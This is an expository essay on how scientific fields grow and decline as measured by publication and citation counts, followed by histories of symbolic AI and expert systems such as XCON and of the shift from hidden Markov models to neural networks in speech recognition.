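Scientific papers avoid some of the problems with lists of innovations, because each paper has a date and databases include papers that led nowhere. If Kuhn's account is right, counts of papers might show it. A new paradigm should attract researchers, normal science should keep them publishing for years, and papers within the paradigm should become scarcer once a rival takes over.

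### Price's ceiling

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, was the first person to attach much importance to such counts. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he pointed out that the scientific literature had grown exponentially for about three centuries, much faster than the population. If this continued, he noted, scientists would eventually outnumber people. Because people and money are limited, growth had to slow and follow a logistic curve towards a ceiling.

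In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) fitted curves to the cumulative number of publications up to 2018 in four databases, one of which goes back to the seventeenth century. A single exponential fitted better than a single logistic for all publications and for the life sciences, while the logistic was slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. A chain of exponentials with different growth rates fitted far better than either.

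| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

At the most recent rate, the literature grew about fifteenfold in the 55 years after Price's book, so anyone who had planned for an early end to the growth would have been badly wrong. This growth does not refute the argument, because a logistic curve looks exponential while far below its ceiling. Bornmann and colleagues also tried the logistic only as a single curve through the whole record, and a recent slowdown would barely show in cumulative totals.

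The changes in rate roughly match industrialization, depressions and the world wars. None clearly matches a scientific revolution, but one would expect that even if Kuhn was right, because the total combines thousands of research communities that change at different times. To find any trace of the cycle, one has to look at individual fields.

### Ideas that spread like diseases

One way to model a single field is to treat its central idea as an infection. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes an early version by Goffman and Newill, in which a researcher who has caught an idea writes a paper that infects its readers.

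Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, fitted models of this type to six fields: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prion diseases, H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. The models divide researchers into those who could take up the idea (S), those learning it (E), those publishing on it (I) and those who have moved on. In the simplest form, with N researchers in all, the yearly flows between these groups are

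new learners = β × I × S / N

learners who begin to publish = κ × E

authors who leave = γ × I

If β is 0.6, κ is 0.25 and γ is 0.2, learning the field takes four years on average, and an author stays active for five. At first each author recruits three others, so the field grows quickly. As the pool of potential recruits shrinks, each author recruits fewer. The combined number of learners and authors stops growing when a third of the original pool is left. Fuller versions of the model also include new researchers entering the pool.

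Bettencourt and colleagues found that epidemic models described all six fields they studied well, with parameters typical of a slow disease that is hard to catch. They also found that the number of new publications rises as a power of the number of new authors. Doubling the number of new authors multiplies new papers by 2.3 if the exponent is 1.2, but by only 1.7 if it is 0.8.

The good fit is limited evidence for the model, because its several adjustable parameters let it follow almost any smooth rise and fall. Researchers also join fields for reasons other than contact with colleagues. For example, work on H5N1 grew after the virus began killing people and poultry.

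The rivalry between two of the six fields, cosmic strings and inflation, is more serious for Kuhn's theory. Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe, and some cosmologists thought they had seeded the galaxies. Inflation offered a different explanation, which measurements of the oldest light in the universe had favoured by about the year 2000. This change is close to one of Kuhn's small revolutions. But a basic epidemic model contains only one idea, so it can explain the decline of cosmic strings only by a shortage of recruits or by authors moving on.

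In the research-cycles model of Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, by contrast, researchers leave a field because further papers in it are worth less. Running out of recruits and exhausting the subject can produce similar publication curves, so counting papers isn't enough to distinguish them.

### One curve for 72 fields

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked for a common pattern in far more fields. They used 1.46 million papers posted up to 2018 on arXiv, an online repository popular with physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Authors label each paper with one or more of 175 subject tags, and the study treated each tag as a field. Because the repository doubled in size about every six years, the study measured each field's share of the papers posted each year rather than its number of papers.

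Singh and colleagues kept a field only if it had at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of the peak. That left 72. They then fitted a Gumbel curve, which rises quickly and falls slowly:

share = (1/β) × e^(−x) × e^(−e^(−x)), where x = (t − α)/β

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the time to its peak, and β sets the curve's width. If α is 12 and β is 5, the field reaches half its peak share after about 7 years, peaks at 12 and falls back to half at about 19. In a statistical test, 66 of the 72 fields showed no significant mismatch with the curve.

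The common curve does not give a typical number of years to peak, because the study rescaled time separately for each field. Fields with a small β, such as the pricing of securities, rose and fell quickly, while materials science did so slowly. The selection rules also excluded any field that took more than about 29 years to peak.

The claim that fields consistently rise and fall is also partly a result of how the fields were selected. The study excluded fields with several peaks, so it could hardly have found that fields revive. Tags are also a poor guide to when a field began. Singh and colleagues explain that only the repository's administrators can create them, and that most date from its early years. Combinatorics, the largest mathematical field in the sample, is centuries older than the repository, so its "creation" stage is the period when mathematicians started posting there.

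A field's share of papers can fall while its output grows. In the example above, the field's share halves in the seven years after its peak, but the repository grows 2.3-fold in that time, so the field then publishes about 16 per cent more papers than it did at its peak.

In the study, papers from a field's earliest stage had about two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in the last stage, and combined more distant subjects. Citations per paper were highest before the field peaked. These findings fit the idea that a small group explores a field and a larger one refines its results, although teams were growing across science during those years anyway.

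Recognizing a new field as it starts would be even harder. *The General Growth Tendency*, which adjusts the growth rates of 37 fields for the growth of the literature as a whole, found that these rates are erratic while a field has fewer than about 50 papers a year.

### What large fields do to new papers

Citations may show whether a mature field still takes up new ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argued that this becomes harder when a field publishes very many papers. In their account, busy readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, and so many new ideas compete for attention that none gets enough to spread. They tested this on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects.

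There is strong evidence that citations become more concentrated as a field grows. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent received 16.7 per cent, and the share going to the less-cited half had fallen from 43.7 to just over 20 per cent.

The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. Across all fields, its correlation from one year to the next rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

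Chu and Evans also used the disruption index, which measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on:

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and C is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If A is 10, B is 5 and C is 5, the score is 0.25.

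| Papers in the field that year | Share scoring above zero | Share among the most disruptive 5% | The same as a number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column, which multiplies the first by the third, shows that a field with a hundred times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. The share of papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply as fields grow, but the largest fields still produce the most of them in total.

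It is also unclear whether field size is the cause. In their supplement, Chu and Evans concede that researchers in a small field might explore until they settle on a fruitful set of classic papers, which then attract more researchers. In that case, a stable canon would be a sign that normal science is going well. Chu and Evans still found a significant effect of field size after accounting for the passage of time, and even veteran researchers cited the classics more when their field was larger. These findings support their explanation but do not rule out the other.

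### When a leading scientist dies

Established researchers, like established papers, may protect an approach. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this in the life sciences, using the deaths of 452 eminent researchers who were still active.

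"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" compares 3,076 small subfields, each built around a paper that a star scientist led in the last five years of life, with 31,142 similar subfields built around the papers of stars who had not died. Software defined the subfields by grouping papers by content, ignoring citations. The study measured how the difference between the two groups changed after each death. Both groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more credible that the deaths caused the change.

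Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by roughly 5 per cent, too little to distinguish confidently from no change. The new work was later cited unusually often. Among non-collaborators, the number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, but the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

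Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The stars had apparently not kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 sat on grant panels of the US National Institutes of Health in their last five years, and three edited journals. Entry rose most where the star's work had been losing momentum, which fits the theory that falling returns create an opening for something new.

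But this renewal was small in scale. The median subfield had only about 58 papers at the time of the death. The newcomers worked on its mainstream questions using more recent ideas from elsewhere, and their papers did not radically displace earlier work, as measured by the disruption index. They also did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced ones they would have written in other subfields. The deaths changed who worked on a problem and how, but within what Azoulay and colleagues regard as a long period of normal science.

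### Is science becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that disruption had fallen sharply almost everywhere. They calculated the disruption index for 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, counting citations in the first five years. According to *Below the Surface* (2026), the average score fell by around 90 per cent for papers and 80 per cent for patents.

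The simplest objection is that reference lists have become longer, so more later papers cite something that a given paper also cited. This raises C without changing anything about the paper. In the earlier example, raising C from 5 to 85 cuts the score from 0.25 to 0.05. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that this alone is enough to push the index towards zero.

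Another objection is that missing data can inflate scores. If a database has no references for a paper, B and C are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) argues that such records drive the reported decline, and that the decline for papers disappears once these records are accounted for. Missing references are common. *Dimensions* (2023) found 13 million publications without references in one large database, mainly because the database had never received the information.

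A few bad records can greatly distort the average score. Suppose real papers always score 0.05 on average and records with missing references score 1. If the share of those records falls from 20 per cent in an early year to 2 per cent in a later one, the overall average drops from 0.24 to 0.07, although science has not changed.

Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). Only 4.3 per cent of the papers in their own data had the maximum disruptiveness score, compared with 23.1 per cent of documents in the data their critics used. They also compared each paper's score with its scores in ten randomized citation networks, and still found a statistically significant decline in disruptiveness after extensive adjustments.

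This answers the claim that the decline is purely an error, but it is weaker evidence about the decline's size. If 4.3 per cent of papers have a score of 1, they add 0.043 to the average. That is large compared with the averages in one of the studies that found a decline, which were 0.09 in 1950 and 0.03 in 2016. With millions of papers, even a small trend will be statistically significant.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, the large majority of which reported a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors. The studies are also less independent than their number suggests, since at least twenty used the same database and most used some version of the same index. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) notes that several definitions of the index are equally defensible and may give different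 results.

The better evidence of decline does not depend on citations. An analysis of the wording of American patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Studies of cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints also found declines, but these are less convincing than they seem because the earliest items in any collection have no recorded predecessors and so tend to look original. When Macher and colleagues added references to patents from before 1976, when the usual data begin, the measured decline in patents' disruptiveness was smaller.

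The average paper has probably become less disruptive, though nobody has measured well by how much. But Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed about the same. If the number of such papers is constant while the literature grows by 5.08 per cent a year, their share falls by about 94 per cent between 1952 and 2010. The supply of breakthroughs can therefore stay steady even as their share falls sharply, although each one takes far more papers, and probably more researchers, than it used to.

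The exceptions are more directly relevant to Kuhn's cycle. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 646,100 AI papers in which average disruptiveness fell from 1950 to 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning spread, which seems to reflect a new approach. But they also cite a 2026 study of AI patents that found a decline over the past two decades in nearly every branch of AI, so the reversal may depend on whether one counts papers or patents.

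### Why a shrinking field may not be a failing one

A count of papers measures effort at least as much as results, so it belongs closer to the effort axis of Foster's diagram than to the performance axis. Bornmann and colleagues cite research finding that scientists' publication rates, adjusted for the number of co-authors, have not risen overall in a century. Most of the growth in papers therefore comes from having more scientists. A field can publish twice as many papers because its funding doubled, without getting any closer to solving its main problem.

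A field can shrink because it succeeded. Few people now study how to eradicate smallpox, because vaccination campaigns had done it by the end of the 1970s. A field can also appear to shrink because its name changes. Researchers once attributed scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, to a "slow virus". In 1982 Stanley Prusiner proposed that it was caused by a misfolded protein, which he called a prion. Papers about slow viruses then became rarer, while work on the same disease expanded under the new name. Here the new name reflected a new theory, but a program that counts keywords would show the same pattern if only the name had changed.

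Fields also split and combine. In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, Chavalarias and Cointet (2013) used the terms in papers to trace how fields descended from one another, and found that fields often renew their ideas by branching or merging. A field that merges into a larger one may disappear from publication and citation counts while its methods reach more people.

Citation counts can also understate how much a result is still used, because researchers stop citing the paper that established it once everybody in the field accepts it. Physicists use Einstein's equation for mass and energy every day, but hardly any cite his 1905 paper.

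## Symbolic AI and expert systems, 1956 to the early 1990s

Symbolic AI was the attempt to make computers intelligent by having them manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. It dominated artificial intelligence from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began as a discipline, until about 1990. In that time it went through two slumps in funding and confidence, which researchers call AI winters. Partly because of this work, programmers now seldom have to plan in advance where each piece of data will sit in memory, and business software routinely applies if-then rules to customers' orders.

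### Problems as searches

The best-known statement of the approach is Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). It defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, expressions made of symbols, and processes that create, change and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the machine can carry out. Newell and Simon hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that people could organise a large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" meant that anything generally intelligent, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

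They added that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, which means generating possible solutions and using rules of thumb to choose what to try next. To solve 5X + 1 = 2X + 10, a crude program would try one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the target form, "X = a number", and removes the differences by subtracting 2X from both sides, then subtracting 1, then dividing by 3.

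Symbolic AI fits Dosi's definition of a paradigm well. Its model problem was search, and its principles came from mathematical logic. Its main tool besides the computer was Lisp, a language John McCarthy created in 1959–60 that lets programs build and rearrange lists of symbols as they run.

The paradigm also led researchers to neglect some approaches. Newell and Simon counted the absence of specific rival hypotheses as evidence for their own, but the rivals they considered were two schools of psychology. They did not discuss artificial neural networks. Most researchers had abandoned these after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in 1969, as Senator (2026) recounts in *Implications for AI Research*. Researchers also postponed work on learning. McCarthy reported in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that most of his colleagues wanted better ways to represent knowledge before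 they tried to make machines acquire it.

### The combinatorial explosion

If a program has B options at each step and a solution takes D steps, it may have to examine B^D possibilities. With ten options, five steps give 100,000 possibilities and ten steps give 10 billion, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Heuristics reduce B, but Newell and Simon called the general-purpose ones "weak methods" because they control this exponential growth without preventing it.

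Theorem provers search for a chain of logical steps from a set of axioms to the statement they are trying to prove. The number of possible chains grows rapidly with their length, and this combinatorial explosion kept defeating the programs. Their designers at first resisted using heuristics to narrow the search, because they could seldom show that a program using them would still find every proof. Other researchers avoided the explosion by working in tiny worlds. The most admired result was Terry Winograd's program, which could discuss a table-top of coloured blocks in English and act on instructions to stack them.

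In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's opinion of AI. After two months' work, he attributed the field's disappointments partly to a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973). Machine translation had consumed enormous sums with little useful result, and the best chess programs played at the level of a good county club player. Winograd's program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about blocks, and Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the program to a much wider subject.

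Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when programmers had built in detailed knowledge of the subject. His main example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He thought general-purpose intelligence was as remote as ever, and predicted that AI would split over the next 25 years into specialised branches tied to their applications. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected in the same volume that basic research on the mechanisms of intelligence was a legitimate aim in itself.

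McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to deal with it. But he conceded that the field had been "only moderately successful". He had also bet £250 that a chess program would beat the Scottish player David Levy by 1978, and lost when Levy beat the best program that year.

Theory had predicted the limit that combinatorial explosion placed on symbolic AI, just as it had predicted the limit on propellers. Unlike Whittle, who turned to the jet engine, most AI researchers looked for a way round the limit within their existing approach.

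### XCON: knowledge in place of search

Work on an alternative to general search began with DENDRAL in the 1960s and was well under way before Lighthill wrote. It led to expert systems, programs that apply a large store of specialised knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to a narrow task. In Dosi's terms this was a new trajectory within the old paradigm. The programs still drew inferences from explicit symbols, and researchers still wrote many of them in Lisp, but improvement now came from adding knowledge. Newell and Simon had themselves pointed in this direction when they noted that chess grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches of the search tree, and that a master may recognise about 50,000 patterns.

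The most famous expert system configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components for its VAX minicomputers, so nearly every order was different, and many omitted a necessary part or combined parts that would not work together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that DEC had already failed three times to automate the checking of orders with conventional programs. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began working on the problem. His program, first called R1 and later XCON, went into regular use in January 1980.

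In a typical rule from McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program turns to checking the outer panel if all the rule's conditions hold. These include that the program is placing modules in a cabinet, that it has chosen a certain type of terminal connector, that a slot of the right kind is free, and that the connector has no space yet on the panel. On each cycle, the program compares every rule with the current state of the order and applies one that fits, preferring a specific rule to a more general one.

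A typical order took XCON about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible continuations at each, which makes 3^1000 possible paths, a number with 478 digits. XCON hardly searched among them because it had enough knowledge to place the components in a sequence that never required undoing a step. McDermott had expected to need rules for detecting and repairing mistakes, but found they were unnecessary.

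McDermott's first 250 rules took three person-months and handled simple orders. With about 750 rules, the program made 12 mistakes on 50 real orders, ten of them in details that DEC's human configurers did not work out at all. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 it was configuring more than 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the savings at $25 million a year, while a course text from the University of Auckland repeats a DEC claim of about $40 million. Neither explains the calculation. Large savings are plausible, though, because customers paid only once their machines worked, and one missing part could delay payment considerably.

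### Why each improvement cost more

XCON kept growing after McDermott handed it over. Polit, who worked at DEC, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that engineers there needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that by 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and that about half of its rules changed every year.

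| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Polit |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| By 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway |

XCON's first 750 rules took less than one person-year. Growing from 700 to 3,500 rules took more than 50 person-years, or at most 56 additional rules per person-year. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because the later work also included correcting old rules and moving the system to a faster programming language. The number of rules also measures the system's size, not its performance. About half of the added rules let XCON handle new kinds of machine or new tasks, such as laying out cables, so its accuracy on VAX orders understates what DEC gained from its spending.

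Upkeep alone can make such a system level off. Suppose a team can write or rewrite W rules a year, and a fraction f of the existing R rules needs rewriting each year. Then

yearly growth in rules = W − f × R

and growth stops when R reaches W / f. If half the rules change every year, a team that can handle 3,000 rules a year gets stuck at 6,000. A plot of rules against cumulative effort would flatten there, like one of Foster's curves, but the ceiling would depend on the size of the team. Doubling the staff would double it.

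Much of the rewriting was needed because DEC's products changed, and any program that described them would have had to change too, whether or not it used AI. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, found that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. Their configurator was also symbolic, but it was much easier to maintain because it kept most product knowledge in one place and flagged contradictions automatically. Large collections of if-then rules may have been near their practical limit by then, but symbolic methods in general were still improving.

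Extracting knowledge from experts was a more basic difficulty, known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. McDermott gave XCON real orders and showed the results to experts. When they explained a mistake they had noticed, they usually remembered several related rules they had not thought to mention before. Special cases eventually needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

Checking orders for special cases and adding a rule for each one almost guarantees diminishing returns. In McDermott's tests, checking an order soon took the experts about an hour. At that rate, finding a special case that arises once in 1,000 orders takes 1,000 hours on average, and the new rule improves only 0.1 per cent of orders. A case ten times rarer takes ten times as long to find, and its rule improves a tenth as many orders. DEC reduced this work by letting users report errors, but reports of rare cases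 still came in slowly.

Expert systems were brittle, meaning that they became unreliable at or beyond the limits of what the experts had told them. Mycin, a medical program, linked symptoms to diseases and could recommend treatment, but as Bobrow and colleagues point out, it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms. It therefore could not reason from physiology about an unfamiliar case, as a doctor can. XCON suffered less because DEC could list every component it sold, while no hospital can list every illness its patients might have.

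### Lisp machines, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

Companies were investing around $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985, according to Senator. Start-ups sold "shells", which were expert systems without the rules, but most of the cost came from the rules, and customers wanted products that already contained them. Symbolics and other firms sold computers designed to run Lisp. The market for these computers collapsed in the late 1980s because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had far more customers and could do the same work for much less. The collapse ruined several AI companies, but it is weak evidence that symbolic AI had reached a ceiling, since the same programs could run on the cheaper machines.

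Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar outcome on a larger scale. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme, costing roughly $400 million, to build computers that would carry out many logical inferences at once. The researchers built them, but by 1992 ordinary computers had improved so much that few customers had a reason to buy special ones. Faster inference also did not supply the missing knowledge.

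Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started Cyc in 1984 to write down the common-sense knowledge that expert systems lacked, such as that dead people stay dead and that a glass of water should be carried upright. Lenat hoped that once Cyc knew enough, it could learn the rest largely by reading, so that returns to effort would rise. By the late 2010s, his team had spent more than a thousand person-years entering about 25 million statements. Cyc found paying customers but never became able to acquire most of its knowledge on its own.

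Senator still calls Cyc perhaps the most significant attempt of its time to record knowledge systematically. Cyc is also the best evidence against hand-coded knowledge as a route to general intelligence. Work on it continued for decades after other investors had left, so a lack of money or patience cannot easily explain why it did not produce general intelligence. But Cyc's developers published few scores on tests also used on other systems, so nobody can say whether or when its performance flattened.

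### Did performance flatten?

Symbolic AI as a whole also had no common measure of performance that could serve as the vertical axis of an S-curve. The percentage of VAX orders configured cannot be compared with the number of theorems proved or illnesses diagnosed.

Chess is the main exception, because its progress did not plateau. Programs went from amateur level in the early 1970s to master level in 1983, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue relied heavily on fast search, using special chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. Newell and Simon had called brute-force chess much less promising than it once seemed, although they knew of no theoretical reason it couldn't work.

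They were right about the combinatorial explosion but underestimated how much hardware would improve. A chess position allows about 35 moves on average. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice, reduces this to about six at best. At the rates Nordhaus estimated, computation became roughly 19,000 times cheaper between 1975 and 1995. That was enough for a chess program to look five or six moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately, which made a great difference to its play. A theorem prover with ten options at every step could have searched only about four steps further, on proofs that might need dozens.

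Research effort, unlike performance, can be measured across the whole field. *Artificial intelligence in perspective* (Bobrow, 1993) reports that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* grew from 300 pages in 1970 to almost 2,400 in 1991. Growth averaged about 10 per cent a year over a period that includes the first winter and the start of the second, although figures for only two years would not show a dip in between. Academic effort evidently did not collapse along with commercial investment.

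In Britain, disappointment with AI came before the funding cuts. Lighthill reported that most researchers he consulted already felt it. An overview published with his report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI afterwards, which extended to the funding body and lasted almost a decade. The cuts therefore probably caused some of Britain's slow progress in those years, much as disk-drive firms caused a plateau by moving their engineers. Newell and Simon maintained that modest resources had always been the main limit on progress. The British government revived funding in the early 1980s largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation plans, while the combinatorial explosion remained as severe as before.

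The causes of the second winter are harder to separate. XCON's returns were falling while investment was still high, yet DEC kept paying for it because it was worth the cost. Investors elsewhere had expected much more. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a personal recollection, blames the difficulty of maintaining rules and the systems' inability to use large amounts of data. Senator adds that some systems solved the wrong problem, since diagnosis, for example, is only a small part of a doctor's job. On this evidence, progress fell short of expectations before funding fell in both slumps, but expectations had risen so high that progress could have fallen short without slowing.

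### What survived

Expert systems spread into ordinary software after the boom ended. Database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their products. Senator counted the papers at an annual conference on AI applications, which then accepted only systems already in use. At most 12 of 30 titles contained "expert" or "knowledge" in 1989, 11 of 16 in 1993 and 4 of 17 in 1995. Over the same years, "expert systems" disappeared from the titles at the main American research conference. Researchers had apparently moved on while companies were still deploying the technology. AT&T's configurator, for instance, could send a valid order to the factory at the push of a button, a task that had previously taken staff one to two weeks.

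This supports the defence that symbolic AI delivered much of what it could and then became too ordinary to count as AI, but not the larger claim that adding rules would lead to general intelligence. The systems that later came closest to general intelligence learned from data.

Theorem proving has had a surprising revival. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, includes a small symbolic program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Neural models now write proofs in Lean, and the checker rejects any that contain a gap. Newell and Simon described problem-solving as a generator that proposes solutions and a test that identifies the right one. The early theorem provers already had a reliable test, but their generators were not selective enough to avoid a combinatorial explosion.

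## Statistical learning and neural networks, measured in speech recognition and translation

DEC's engineers kept XCON useful by writing more rules. In statistical learning, programmers instead choose a general model, and a computer estimates its parameters from examples such as recorded speech or existing translations. Speech recognition and machine translation moved from hand-written rules to statistical models and then to neural networks. Both fields have long records of scores on shared tests, which symbolic AI as a whole never had.

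### Hidden Markov models and n-grams

In 1972 Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, joined IBM, where he came to lead a group that treated speech recognition like decoding a message from a noisy line. Among all the word sequences a speaker might have said, the group's program looked for the one with the highest value of

P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce the recorded sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words.

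A hidden Markov model (HMM) supplies the first factor. It represents a word as a chain of states, each covering part of a speech sound. About a hundred times a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and produces a short slice of sound with a probability that depends on the state. The states are "hidden" because a microphone records only the sound, so the program must calculate which states most probably produced it.

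An n-gram model supplies the second factor by counting short sequences of words. Suppose "it is" appears 10,000 times in the training text, followed by "too" 100 times and by "two" 20 times. The probability of the next word is then 1 per cent for "too" and 0.2 per cent for "two". The two words sound identical, so the program writes "too" because it is more probable.

A three-word model is plainly a poor theory of language, because it looks back only two words and cannot connect a verb with a subject ten words earlier. A vocabulary of 20,000 words also allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, far more than any training text contained. Jelinek called a 1991 conference paper "Up from Trigrams!", but researchers struggled for years to improve much on three-word models. They knew what would limit these models, but not how far error rates could fall first.

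By the mid-1980s, IBM had a speech recogniser with a 20,000-word vocabulary, but users had to train it on their own voices first and pause between words. In 1988, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, Carnegie Mellon University's Sphinx could recognise continuous speech without training on the speaker's voice, though its vocabulary was only about 1,000 words.

### Error rates in speech recognition

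DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for much of this work. From the late 1980s the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave competing teams the same recordings and scored their transcripts:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

NIST's *Speech to Text* chart, which covers 1988 to 2003, plots read speech, spontaneous speech, news broadcasts and telephone conversations separately. NIST kept adding harder material as systems improved, so a single line through each year's newest test would hide much of the progress.

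Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest error rate on news broadcasts fell from 16.2 per cent in 1997 to 13.5 per cent in 1998. Telephone calls were much harder. In autumn 1997 the best systems got 35 per cent of the words wrong in calls between strangers and 54 per cent in calls between friends and relatives. IBM put its error rate on telephone speech at 43 per cent in 1995 and about 15 per cent in 2004. The recordings differed, but if the figures are roughly comparable, its error rate fell by about 11 per cent a year.

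Progress on English telephone speech then slowed until about 2010. The slowdown does not by itself show that HMMs had reached their ceiling, because research effort also shifted to other tasks. DARPA's main programme on English telephone speech ended in the mid-2000s, and its successor concentrated on Arabic and Chinese. NIST began a new series of tests in April 2002, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, and after 2004 the tests mainly used recorded meetings. Part of the slowdown may therefore resemble the plateaus at Control Data and Fujitsu.

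The best evidence on the change of method comes from a test that NIST first used in March 2000. Half of its phone calls are from the Switchboard collection, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and the other half are calls between friends and relatives from the CallHome collection.

| Published | System | Switchboard error | CallHome error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | HMM without a deep network | 18.6% | 33.0% | 25.8% |
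| 2013 | HMM with a deep network | 12.6% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| 2014 | Deep Speech, a neural network without an HMM | 12.6% | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.4% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| December 2017 | Capio | 5.0% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| April 2020 | A later neural network | 4.9% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The first two systems learned from the same recordings, about 300 hours of calls. The new technology began as a part of the old one, when a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers, replaced one component of the HMM. This change removed 29 per cent of the errors.

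The amount of training data mattered at least as much. Wizwand's *Speech Recognition on Hub5'00 Full (test)*, a compilation of published results, lists an average error of 25.9 per cent for Deep Speech when trained on only the 300 hours, no better than the HMM without a deep network. With about 2,000 more hours, its error fell to 16 per cent. Researchers who compared the two methods only on the smaller collection would have had no reason to give up the HMM.

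From 2013 to 2016 the average error fell by about 23 per cent a year. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) announced that Microsoft's system had passed professional transcribers, who got 5.9 per cent of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3 per cent on CallHome. The date when machines overtook people depends on which transcribers they are compared with, and those hired by IBM had error rates of 5.1 and 6.8 per cent. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) therefore concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

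Later gains were small. The volunteer-maintained list *wer are we* records word error rates on Switchboard of 5.0 per cent in December 2017 and 4.9 per cent in April 2020, although the later system did worse on CallHome. The best published figure by June 2022 was 4.3 per cent.

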